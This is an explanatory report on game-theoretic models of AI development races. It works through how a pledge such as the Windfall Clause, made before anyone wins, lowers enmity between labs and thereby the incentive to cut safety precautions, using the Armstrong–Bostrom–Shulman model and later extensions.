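# Sharing AI gains in advance to reduce risk-taking in development races

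## What does it mean to share AI gains in advance, and why might that make a race safer?

A sharing pledge is a commitment by developers of advanced AI, made before any of them has won the race to build it, to give part of the winner's gains to others. The recipients may be the losing developers, charities or the public. The best-known version, the Windfall Clause, grew out of work on how to spread the wealth that AI might create. Game theorists, who study choices that depend on other people's choices, have since asked whether the same promise could make the race less dangerous. They reason that a developer with less to lose by coming second has less reason to take safety risks to win.

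### Two labs and a month of tests

Take two equally able labs, A and B, each a month of safety tests away from releasing a powerful AI system. If both run the tests, they have even odds of finishing first, and the winner's system will work safely. A lab that skips the tests while its rival runs them gains a month and wins for certain, but its system then has a one in five chance of failing so badly that nobody gains anything. Put the value of a safe win at 100 and give the loser nothing. (These are invented figures, picked to keep the sums easy.)

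If both labs test, each has an even chance of winning 100, so its expected gain is 50. If only Lab A skips testing, it is sure to win, and even with a one-in-five chance of ruin its expected gain rises to 80. Lab B has the same incentive to skip. Testing is even less attractive to a lab that suspects its rival will skip, because it would then be sure to lose and get 0. So both skip, which leaves them with even odds of winning and a one-in-five chance of ruin. Each now has an expected gain of 40, less than the 50 it would have had if both had tested.

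Formal models call this a *race*, a contest in which several teams try to build advanced AI first and can gain speed by taking fewer safety precautions. The *prize* is what the winner gains if its AI works safely, whether profit, market share or power. A *disaster* is the failure of an unsafe AI, and in these models it destroys the prize for every team. A team's *safety level*, written s, is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if that team wins; here s is 1 for a lab that tests and 0.8 for a lab that skips testing. Both labs skipping is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no team gains by changing only its own choice. Lab A would prefer that both test, but it cannot bring that about alone. If it tests while B skips, its payoff drops from 40 to 0.

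This can happen without any team deciding to be reckless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which sets out the basic mathematical model of such a race, describes a gradual version. Each team cuts its precautions slightly, the others cut theirs in response, and this continues until no team gains by cutting further, by which point the danger may be very high.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat the race as a collective action problem between companies. Writing from inside OpenAI, they believed that many AI companies would prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society. The argument for sharing relies on that belief, because an arrangement among rivals will not change a lab that would skip safety tests even without competition. Competitive pressure is evident in the industry today.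 Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, cites the objection that a lab which slows its capability research may lose commercial leadership, and notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, sets no limit on speed.

### The argument, and where it can break

Now let the two labs agree beforehand that the winner will hand 40 of its 100 to the loser.

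| What the labs do | A's expected gain if the winner keeps everything | A's expected gain if the loser receives 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 50 | 50 |
| A skips, B tests | 80 | 48 |
| A tests, B skips | 0 | 32 |
| Both skip | 40 | 40 |

When both labs test or both skip testing, the agreement doesn't change their average payoffs, since each is as likely to pay as to receive. Without the agreement, skipping while B tests is worth 30 more to A than testing alongside B. With it, skipping is worth 2 less, so a lab that trusts its rival to test has no reason to skip.

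Stated generally, the argument runs:

1. Cutting safety raises a team's chance of winning.
2. The appeal of cutting safety grows with the gap between winning and losing.
3. A promised share of the prize narrows that gap.
4. So rivals cut safety less.

Each of these can fail. First, cutting safety may not help a team win. Armstrong and colleagues find less danger in their model when skill counts for far more than risk-taking, because a team then gains very little by skimping on safety. Askell and colleagues also describe ordinary forces that reward safe products (buyers who pay less for unsafe ones, damage to reputation, lawsuits, regulation). They add that being first is not always worth much, because a later entrant can copy the front-runner's research and learn from its market. They think these forces apply more weakly to AI companies, partly because buyers can hardly judge how safe a complex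 AI system is. Their analysis therefore assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, and they present it as the pessimistic case. People do seem to respond to such an advantage. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the unsafe option even where it carried the highest private risk, because it brought speed and a better payoff.

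Narrowing the gap between winner and loser can leave some of the risk in place, because a lab's reasons to cut safety don't all depend on that gap. A lab may want to be early whether or not it beats its rivals, because revenue that comes sooner is worth more. And, as Gan stresses, part of the danger from a lab's speed falls on others, so the lab may find a risk worth taking even when it hardly cares who wins.

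A promise to share the gains only works if rivals believe it. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) concede in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that a winner might gain enough power to disrupt the legal proceedings against it. The prize also has to be divisible. Profit is easy to split, but it is much less obvious how a winner would hand over 40 per cent of a military lead.

The effect also depends on who receives the money. A payment to the loser takes from the winner and gives to its rival, so a gap of 100 against 0 becomes 60 against 40. If the same 40 goes to a charity, each lab gets whatever satisfaction the charity's work gives it, whichever lab wins, and the labs compete only for the remaining 60. Bova and colleagues, who added a donation of this kind to the 2013 model, also explain its effect on safety as competition for a smaller part of the market. But the gap between winning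 and losing has to shrink relative to the loss that a disaster would bring, and a donation that neither lab values lowers both in the same proportion. In that case, skipping while B tests is worth 48 to lab A and testing alongside B is worth 30, the same ratio as 80 to 50, so A skips as before.

Even a share that reaches the loser may be too small. If the labs had agreed on 20 instead of 40, skipping while the rival tests would still be worth 64, well above the 50 from testing. A share of 40 still leaves a reason to skip, as the bottom half of the table shows. A lab that expects its rival to skip gets 32 by testing and 40 by skipping, so it skips too. Everyone testing and everyone skipping are now both Nash equilibria. A lab stops gaining from following a rival's shortcut only when the split is even. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that favour cooperation, including a limited gain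 from betraying a partner and a limited loss when the partner betrays you. The share of 40 improves both by cutting the reward for betrayal from 80 to 48 and raising the victim's return from 0 to 32. They also list high trust, which the labs would have to establish by other means.

### The Windfall Clause and its first purpose

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He proposed a "common good principle", under which developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, and suggested that a firm could follow it by adopting a "windfall clause". Shareholders would receive profits as usual up to some very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and everything above the ceiling would go to humanity as a whole. Bostrom thought this would cost a firm practically nothing, since hardly any firm would ever reach the ceiling.

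Colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, liked the proposal but did not pursue it for some years because they doubted it was legal. Company directors owe a duty to shareholders, and a promise to give away future profits looks like a breach of that duty. Cullen O'Keefe studied the question as an intern in the summer of 2018 and concluded that American corporate law permits such a contract, as he recounts in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020).

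*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) defines the Clause as an early commitment by AI firms to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits that a firm could not earn without breakthroughs in AI that transform the economy. The commitment should be in force before any single firm has a serious prospect of such profits, and the money should benefit humanity broadly, with special attention to any harm from the AI that earned it. The longer report that followed, also called *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), puts the threshold at roughly 1 per cent of the world's economic output, with payments that rise as profits do. By comparison, the profits of Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, were about 0.06 per cent of world output. Signing is voluntary, but once a firm has signed, the promise is supposed to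 bind it as a contract.

The first purpose of sharing gains in advance was distribution. The 2019 paper gives four motives: to support people who lose their jobs to automation, limit inequality, provide a financial cushion during an abrupt economic change, and strengthen the norm that firms should develop AI for the common good. None of these motives depends on whether rivals skip safety work while they race.

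A pledge to share gains could also reduce opposition to the firm that makes it. The 2020 report suggests that a firm might sign the Clause to earn goodwill with customers and staff and to lower its political risk, the danger that governments or activists will act against it. A government may hesitate to seize a company that has promised to share its profits with the world, if only because other countries would object. In the interview, O'Keefe applies the idea to whole societies and supposes that people and countries who expect to gain from AI will be less likely to take destabilising actions.

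Changing how the racing labs behave before anyone has won is a separate aim from either of these, and the same payment can achieve one aim and fail at another. If the two labs agreed to split the prize evenly between their own shareholders, they might remove all the pressure to race but do nothing for the unemployed. A fund that paid every person on Earth an equal sum would be far fairer, yet it would do little for safety if the labs attached no value to it. Sharing makes a race safer only if it changes how the labs behave during the race. Bova and colleagues, who worked out this effect for the Windfall Clause, call it surprising that a proposal originally aimed at equity should also promote safety.

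It is not clear that O'Keefe had this argument in mind in 2020. His interviewer, Lucas Perry, suggested that a firm would not want a competitor to keep its whole windfall. O'Keefe was unsure that spreading risk between firms was much of an argument, since under corporate law firms are generally supposed to ignore risk as such and leave investors to diversify. That is a fair doubt about the Clause as insurance, but it doesn't affect the safety argument, because the labs in the table consider only their expected payoff and the share of 40 still changes their best choice.

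### Why the promise has to come before the result

A pledge affects a race only by changing what the labs expect. Lab A decides whether to run its tests before it knows who will win, and the 40 affects that decision because A is already counting on it. If the winner instead pledged nothing and later gave 40 away out of generosity, the gift might do just as much good in the world, but it would come too late to affect whether the labs ran their tests.

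It is also easier for labs to agree before the race ends, when each may still end up either paying or receiving. Both gain if the pledge leads them to test instead of skipping tests. Afterwards, the winner would give up 40 and get nothing in return. O'Keefe makes a similar point about nations using the veil of ignorance, a philosophical device in which people choose rules without knowing their own place under them. People who did not know whether they would live in an industrial country or a late developer would probably want a more equal division of the gains. Racing labs really are partly ignorant of their future position, though less so as one of them pulls ahead.

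Signing the Clause becomes more expensive as a firm's chance of success grows. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm that earns $5 trillion a year from 2060 and owes about $488 billion of it annually under the Clause. If the firm has a 1 per cent chance of such success, they estimate the expected cost of signing in 2019 at about $649 million in 2010 dollars, roughly 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. If success were certain, the cost would be $64.9 billion. Signing early is also easier to justify legally, because courts should judge directors by the expected cost when they sign, not by what the firm eventually owes. O'Keefe thinks a firm very close to artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human abilities, probably could not justify signing at all.

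Bova and colleagues are more hopeful about firms that sign late. They calculate that firms that already know each other's capabilities would often still gain by signing, as long as they have not yet run the race. The 2020 report gives a more practical reason to start early, which is that talks held while economic circumstances are "calm" are likely to produce better decisions than talks held after some parties have grown much richer and the rest resent it.

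## How does the cost of losing raise the risk of disaster in the basic race model?

The two labs in the earlier example were equally able, and each could only run its tests or skip them. Real teams differ in how good they are at building AI, and they can cut their precautions by any amount. Armstrong and colleagues allow for both in their race model, published as a technical report in 2013 and in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. They also assign a number to how much a team minds losing, so the model can be used to calculate how the danger changes when teams mind losing less.

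### The rules of the race

In the basic model, n teams race to develop AI. Each has a capability c, which Bova and colleagues describe as how fast it could develop AI with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions. Capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest score, c − s, wins.

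Any increase in safety therefore reduces a team's speed by the same amount. A team with capability 0.7 that chooses a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.2. It loses to a weaker team with capability 0.6 and a safety level of 0.3, which scores 0.3 and then releases a system with a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

The *capability range*, μ, is the most that teams can differ in skill. No team can raise its score by more than 1 by cutting safety, so μ determines how much skill matters relative to safety cuts. If μ is 0.1, the least able team can overtake the most able by lowering its safety level by slightly more than 0.1. If μ is 10, most gaps in skill are too large for a team to close by cutting safety.

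A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e is *enmity*, which measures how bad a rival's safe win is for the team, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). At an enmity of 0.4, a team gets 0.6 from a rival's safe win. The two labs in the earlier example had an enmity of 1 because the loser got nothing.

Enmity in this model can exist without hostility. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model to races between states and traces enmity to two sources, existing rivalry and the technology itself. Rivalry led the American government to override some of Robert Oppenheimer's concerns about the atomic bomb, because it feared that Germany would get there first. It would presumably not have run the same risk to beat Britain. The technology matters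 because it affects how much a state loses by coming second. That loss is small for an ordinary new fighter jet, so a state building one has little reason to cut corners, even against a bitter enemy. Among companies, as Bova and colleagues point out, enmity may be low because being first brings only a modest advantage or because a disaster would damage an economy they all depend on.

If two teams have the same safety level s, winning is worth s to either of them and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so a team gains es by overtaking its rival. This gain shrinks as safety falls, because winning is worth less when the system will probably fail. Teams therefore usually stop cutting safety before it reaches zero.

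### When no team knows how able it is

Suppose n teams have all chosen the same safety level, and none knows its own capability or anyone else's. Each has a 1/n chance of winning. One team now considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

The cut wins it those races in which its best rival would have finished ahead by less than ε. The probability of such a narrow loss is ε/μ, however many teams there are, and each race it wins in this way is worth es. The gain is therefore ε × es/μ. Against this, the team's system is now less safe by ε in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

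s = μ/(en),

with a maximum of 1. Above that level a team gains by cutting safety, and below it a team gains by adding some. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

For two teams and a capability range of 1, the formula for the safety level becomes 1/(2e), where e is the enmity. At an enmity of 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is one half. The risk falls to a third at an enmity of 0.75 and to zero at 0.5.

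The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* gives a more general test. A developer should move effort from safety to speed only if the proportional fall in its chance of building safe AI, divided by the proportional rise in its chance of winning, is smaller than the proportional loss it suffers when a rival wins. Here these quantities are ε/s, nε/μ and e, so the developer should cut safety whenever s is above μ/(en), the same answer as before.

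Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI teams knew little about their own capability, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which route would lead there. Emery-Xu and colleagues regard complete ignorance of capability as a lower limit on what teams know, since in practice competitors are likely to have at least some understanding of how to build the technology.

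### When each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its own capability, x, can work out how likely it is to win, and more capable teams choose more safety. A strong team will probably win whatever it does, so any risk it adds is likely to matter. A weak team seldom wins, so low safety rarely harms it, and taking more risk is its best hope of winning.

The probability that a team with capability x is the most able of n teams is (x/μ) multiplied by itself n − 1 times. If it cuts its safety slightly, it overtakes teams that are slightly stronger. How many it overtakes depends on how closely the scores are packed, which in turn depends on s′, the rate at which safety rises with capability. If s′ is close to 1, a stronger team spends nearly all its extra capability on precautions and ends up with almost the same score. When the gain from overtaking equals the cost of the added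 risk,

es(n − 1)/(1 − s′) = x,

and the solution is s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1. For two teams this is x/(1 + e). At an enmity of 1, a team with capability 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.45 and a team with capability 0.2 chooses 0.1.

This solution depends on the more capable team always having the higher score. Armstrong and colleagues assumed this, reasoning that a team would give up some capability if having more made it less likely to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues later proved it for a two-team version in which luck also affects who wins.

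### When every team knows everyone's capability

With public information, the leader's safety level depends on Δ, its lead in capability over the second-placed team. Suppose enmity is 0.5, the lead is 0.2 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team can overtake only by setting its own safety level below 0.2, and winning at that level is worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth half of 0.4, or 0.2, so the second team has no reason to overtake.

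If the leader were more careful and chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake with a level just under 0.3. That would give the second team a payoff of almost 0.3, more than the 0.25 it would get by losing, so the leader has to choose a lower level. The highest level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake is the lead divided by the enmity (Δ/e), capped at 1. With the same lead of 0.2 but an enmity of 1, that level is only 0.2.

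To get the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues average the winner's chance of disaster over all the capabilities that the teams might have.

| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Risk of disaster with a small capability range | Risk of disaster with a larger range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), if μ < en | 0 |
| Own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)], if μ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] |
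| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)], if μ < e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] |

In all three cases the risk falls as the capability range grows, and it never rises when enmity falls. For two teams and a capability range of 1, the formulas give these risks:

| Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
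| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 33% | 0% |

The two figures of 67 per cent arise in different ways. With private information, the winner has an average capability of two thirds and chooses a safety level of half its capability, so its safety level averages one third. With public information, the winner's safety level equals its lead, which also averages one third.

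Lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 eliminates the risk of disaster when teams know nothing, but reduces it by only 25 percentage points with public information and 11 with private information. A pledge that lowered enmity by a given amount could therefore reduce the risk a lot or very little, depending on what the teams know.

### Why more information can add danger

Teams that know nothing about capabilities are always at least as safe as teams that know something. Without that knowledge, each team expects the same chance of winning, so each has the same stake in its own system being safe. Once teams learn their own capability, the weak ones see that they have little to lose by taking risks. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a harm that comes from people knowing something true.

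Letting teams know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own can raise or lower the risk, depending on enmity and the capability range. At an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer than private information in the table, because a team that can see it is far behind has no reason to try to catch up. But with an enmity of 1 and a capability range of 10, the risk is about 1 per cent with private information and nearly 10 per cent with public information. This is because, with private information, a dangerous system wins only if every team is weak, which soon becomes very unlikely as the capability range grows. With public information, the top two teams only need to be close, which is much more common.

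These results rely on a strict rule that the highest score always wins, however small the lead. The forum post compares this rule to a cliff. A tiny cut in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory, so it is nearly always worth making. The post argues that a real race has no such cliff, because a developer that spends less on speed may still win by luck.

Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. In their two-team version, a higher score only improves a team's odds, by an amount that depends on a parameter, m, which they call decisiveness. At an m of 6, for example, a team that is 0.1 ahead wins about 65 per cent of the time. When m is very low, scores hardly affect who wins, and both teams choose full safety. As m rises without limit, the results approach those of the 2013 model. For an enmity of 0.9 and a capability range of 1.44,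 public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above about 6, and less dangerous when m is below that. The warning against openness therefore applies to races in which a small lead is nearly certain to win, which they think is more likely in the final stages of a race or in a well-established field.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Had the Americans known the true position, they would have had less reason to hurry. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, showed publicly that the Soviet space programme was slightly ahead, so President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme new priority. These examples are weak evidence for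 the mechanism, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to match the model's predictions and because the main danger in the missile race was the growing arsenals, not an accident during development.

### What happens as enmity approaches zero

Teams that hardly care who wins should have little reason to cut safety. The model's formulas fit this expectation when teams have no information or public information, but not when they have private information. In that case, with two teams and a capability range of 1, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), where e is enmity. As enmity approaches zero, this level approaches x rather than 1, which would be full safety. The winner's capability averages two thirds, so a one-in-three risk of disaster remains. Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss this limit, and the explanation that follows is an original, unpublished derivation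 from their equations.

When enmity is 0.1, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/1.1, which leaves it with a score of x/11. Every score then lies between 0 and about 0.09, however much the teams differ in capability. A team with capability 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.73 and has an expected payoff of 0.73. If it raised its safety level to 0.81, its score would drop below zero and it would lose to every possible rival. The winner would probably be less capable and less careful, with an average safety level of only 0.45, so the team's expected payoff would fall to 0.41.

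The same effect appears in the equation for private information. As enmity falls, the reward for overtaking a rival, es, gets smaller. But the scores also move closer together, so a given cut in safety lets a team overtake more rivals. The term 1/(1 − s′) represents this, and it equals (1 + e)/e, which grows as e shrinks. Multiplying the two gives (1 + e)s, so the e that was shrinking the reward cancels out. Strong teams keep cutting safety because they want to stop less careful teams from winning, even when they would be quite happy to lose to a careful one.

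At an enmity of exactly 0, full safety for everyone is also an equilibrium. Every team then gets 1, the highest possible payoff, so none can do better by changing its choice. At any enmity above 0, full safety is no longer an equilibrium. Suppose enmity is 0.1, everyone is fully safe, and a team with capability 0.05 lowers its safety level by 0.01. It wins only one race in twenty, so the extra risk lowers its payoff by 0.0005 on average, while the extra races it wins by overtaking raise its payoff by about 0.0009. Weak teams therefore begin to reduce safety. Stronger teams then risk losing to a less careful team, so they reduce safety too.

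The remaining third is probably not much cause for worry, because it depends on the cliff. The weakest team can be reckless without losing anything only because it has practically no chance of winning. Under the rule that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, every team might get lucky. Suppose the least careful team has a chance P of winning. If it raises its safety level by ε, it gains εP from safer wins. Its chance of winning falls by at most mεP, and each race it loses as a result lowers its payoff by at most e, because whoever beats it is at least as careful. So it gains by being more careful whenever e is below 1/m, and the only equilibrium left is full safety for everyone. This bound is also an original derivation. At an m of 6, the danger would be gone once enmity fell below about 0.17. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that safety becomes complete as enmity vanishes in a variant with private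 information where the loser's precautions also count. The one-third limit is still a warning about highly decisive races, where m is large and enmity would have to be very low before the risk disappeared.

### What the model leaves out

The teams move only once, so no team can watch a rival slow down and do the same, or speed up again when the rival cheats. Armstrong and colleagues calculate only where the gradual cutting of precautions ends, not the steps along the way. This matters for the result about information, because in a race that unfolds over time, secrecy can add to the danger by making restraint harder to maintain. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that keep choosing how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of what that research can make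 safe. In their model, a slower pace is harder to sustain if the firms can hide their latest capabilities until they deploy them.

In the model, developers' capabilities are independent, and every value in the range is equally likely. Developers who hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers may be closer in capability than this implies. Public information is dangerous when rivals are close, so the formula may understate the risk for such developers.

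In the basic model, all teams also have the same enmity and suffer equally from a disaster. Bova and colleagues suggest that a disaster could hit every firm equally if it led to a complete ban on the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the harm from a disaster vary between states. They find that a state which minds disaster less takes more risk, and that a more cautious rival cuts its own safety in response. Leaders and laggards can also have different incentives. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries racing to build superintelligence and identifies four kinds of strategic situation. Two match the 2013 findings, one in which both sides put safety first and one that prevails when they are nearly level. The other two are new, and the model allows for a leader that would rather pause while the laggard still expects to gain more by racing to close the gap.

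Each team in the model chooses its probability of disaster directly, so it knows exactly how safe its system will be. Actual developers have to estimate that probability and may get it badly wrong. The model also assumes that only the winner's system can cause harm, although a team that eventually loses may run dangerous tests during the race. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, safety falls because each team bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness. For two teams with no information, an enmity of 1 and a capability range of 1, their formula gives a risk of 75 per cent, up from 50 per cent, when the higher score always wins.

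Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged several of these gaps. They listed uncertain information, unequal enmity, uncertainty about safety and a race that develops over time as possible refinements, and they set aside enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. They considered the simple model good enough for "useful insights", but they were more guarded in the abstract of the 2016 version, where they wrote that the model points the way to safer development only if its results persist in more realistic analysis.

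The technology largely fixes the capability range, so they suggested steering research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage. They thought enmity was easier to change, for example by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They added that secrecy might make some races safer but could hinder the trust that such agreements need.

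## How does a promised share change how much risk a rival takes?

In the 2013 race model, enmity covers everything that makes a rival's safe win unwelcome. A promise to share the prize changes one part of this, what the loser ends up with. Calculating how much safer a race becomes requires converting the promised share into a new level of enmity and using that level in the safety formulas. The conversion depends on who receives the money and how much the teams value it.

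### When the winner pays the loser

Take two teams that care only about their own part of the prize. The winner keeps 1 − σ and hands σ, the *loser's share*, to the other team. If the winner's AI has a safety level of s, winning is worth (1 − σ)s and losing is worth σs. Armstrong and colleagues use a scale on which a safe win is worth 1, so both amounts have to be divided by 1 − σ. Losing to a safe rival is then worth σ/(1 − σ), and enmity is whatever that falls short of 1:

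e = 1 − σ/(1 − σ) = (1 − 2σ)/(1 − σ).

Enmity is 1 if the loser gets nothing and 0 if the gains are split evenly. If the loser gets a quarter of the gains, it has a third as much as the winner, so enmity is two thirds.

The table applies this to a dangerous race between two teams, with a capability range of 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues did not model this kind of payment, so the conversion and the figures are this report's own calculations from their formulas.

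| Loser's share | Enmity | Risk of disaster, no information | Risk, private information | Risk, public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 10% | 0.89 | 72% | 82% | 81% |
| 25% | 0.67 | 62.5% | 80% | 75% |
| 40% | 0.33 | 25% | 75% | 52% |
| About 43% | 0.25 | 0 | 73% | 42% |

Small shares reduce risk very little. When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, giving the loser a tenth of the prize lowers the risk by only 3 percentage points, and giving it a quarter lowers it by 12.5. But raising the share from 40 to about 43 per cent eliminates the remaining 25 points.

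The payment has two opposing effects, which explain this lopsided pattern. It narrows the gap between winning and losing, which makes a team less eager to cut safety, but it also leaves the winner with less to lose if its own system fails. A share of 10 per cent narrows the gap by a fifth, from 1 to 0.8, but it also shrinks the winner's part by a tenth, from 1 to 0.9, which undoes about half of the benefit. Enmity therefore falls by only a ninth.

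The second reason is that safety varies inversely with enmity, so a similar reduction in enmity raises safety several times more when enmity is already low. In this race the safety level is 0.25 divided by enmity. Lowering enmity from 1 to 0.89 raises safety from 0.25 to 0.28, while lowering it from 0.33 to 0.25 raises safety from 0.75 to 1.

The opening example of two labs also had a threshold, at a payment of 37.5 out of 100. A smaller payment changed nothing, because a lab could only test or skip testing. In the 2013 model, teams can adjust their precautions by any amount, so any extra sharing reduces risk a little, but most of the improvement still comes when the promised share is already large.

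The share needed to remove the risk depends on how close the teams are in capability. With no information and a capability range of 1, promising the loser a third of the prize is enough. If the range is only 0.1, a small cut in safety can outweigh almost any difference in capability, so the loser has to receive nearly 49 per cent.

When more teams compete, the winner has to give up much more of the prize to remove the risk. Suppose there are five teams, again with no information and a capability range of 0.5, and the winner divides the share it gives up equally among the four losers. Without sharing, the risk is 90 per cent. Giving up 43 per cent of the prize would remove all the risk in a race between two teams, but with five it only lowers the risk to 88 per cent, because each loser gets less than 11 per cent while the winner keeps 57. To remove the risk, the winner has to give up about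 78 per cent, which leaves it with 22 per cent and each loser with almost 20.

In the private information column, risk hardly changes whatever share is promised, because a team that would receive a payment from the winner still wants to keep less careful rivals from winning.

### Teams that a small part of the prize would satisfy

All of this assumes that a team values a prize twice as large twice as much. Few people value money that way. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on competition over resources, contrasts proportional value with a logarithmic scale, on which going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. If the prize is enormous, a team might get most of what it wants from a small share.

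Suppose that a fraction x of the prize is worth 1 − exp(−x/0.05) to a team, where exp is the exponential function. Five per cent of the prize then gives the team 63 per cent of the satisfaction that the whole would, and 10 per cent gives it 86 per cent. The figure of 0.05 is invented, and represents a team that a small part of the prize would nearly satisfy.

If the winner passes on 10 per cent of the prize, that share is worth 0.86 to the loser, and the remaining 90 per cent is worth almost as much to the winner as the whole prize. Enmity falls from 1 to about 0.14, well below the 0.25 required for full safety when teams have no information and the capability range is 0.5. A share of 7 per cent would be enough for full safety under these conditions.

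The next table compares the two kinds of team with a third, which values money logarithmically, so each doubling of its wealth matters equally to it. This team already owns wealth equal to 1 per cent of the prize and keeps that wealth even after a disaster. All the figures are original calculations for two teams with no information and a capability range of 0.5.

| Loser's share | Risk if teams value the prize in proportion | Risk if value is logarithmic | Risk if a small part nearly satisfies them |
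|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2% | 74% | 67% | 63% |
| 5% | 74% | 59% | 32% |
| 10% | 72% | 47% | 0 |
| 25% | 62.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 25% | 0 | 0 |

Without a pledge to share, easily satisfied teams take exactly the same risks as greedy ones, because the loser gets nothing and that is equally bad for both. Modest wants make a race safer only when the loser can count on receiving something. For easily satisfied teams, the first few per cent promised produce nearly all of the reduction in risk, whereas for teams that value a share in proportion to its size, most of the reduction comes from the last few per cent before an even split.

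The risk still depends on what the teams know. At a share of 10 per cent, easily satisfied teams face a risk of about 25 per cent with public information and 71 per cent with private information. For teams that value the prize in proportion, the corresponding figures are 81 and 82 per cent.

### Are the racers that easily satisfied?

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, come closest to making this case. They argue that for most actors, the value of each extra unit of wealth falls fairly quickly as they get richer. Since nobody yet knows who will build advanced AI, most would therefore gain from something like insurance, in which the winner shares part of its gains with everyone else. They think the same is probably true of power, and suggest that most people would rather be sure of control over their own life than take a 10 per cent chance of controlling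 ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none.

They also argue from the size of the prize. If superintelligence made the economy vastly larger, a small fraction of output could nearly satisfy every value that has diminishing returns. For example, giving every person on Earth an income of $40,000 a year with 5 per cent of world output would require an economy 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017, or about six doublings. They imagine a state so rich that 0.1 per cent of its output could give everyone in the world an excellent life. Giving 0.1 per cent instead of nothing would then matter a great deal, while raising the share from 0.1 to 10 per cent would matter much less. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

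The last column of the table shows this pattern, but Bostrom and colleagues use it to argue about how the gains should be divided. They discuss races separately, as a coordination failure that could lead developers to neglect safety. Applying the pattern to races is natural, and the 2013 model supports doing so under certain conditions. Whether those conditions hold depends on what the competitors want, and what most people want is only indirect evidence of that.

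A company may not value extra money less as it gets richer. O'Keefe said corporate law generally expects directors to ignore risk as such, and directors who do so should value a certain $1 billion and a one-in-ten chance of $10 billion equally. The company's founder might prefer the certain $1 billion because it already feels like plenty. A loser's share that would reduce risk-taking in a race between founders could therefore be far too small for a race between boards that answer to shareholders.

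Some idealistic aims are also proportional. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the stars within humanity's reach could support roughly 10³⁵ human lives over the remaining life of the universe. A team that wanted to create as many good lives as possible would value the last tenth of those resources as much as the first. Even if it were entirely unselfish, it might keep cutting corners on safety unless it was promised nearly half the prize.

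One such team can spoil the effect without destroying it. Suppose the winner promises 10 per cent and only one of the two teams is easily satisfied, while the other values the prize in proportion. With no information and a capability range of 0.5, the risk comes to about 43 per cent, compared with 0 if both were easily satisfied and 72 per cent if neither were. The easily satisfied team chooses a safety level of 0.66 and its rival chooses 0.54. The more careful team is slower, so it wins only 29 per cent of the time. Its rival is nevertheless much safer than the 0.28 it would choose against a team like itself, because it is already likely to win and has less to gain from a further cut. (This too is an original calculation, and it assumes that each team knows what the other wants.)

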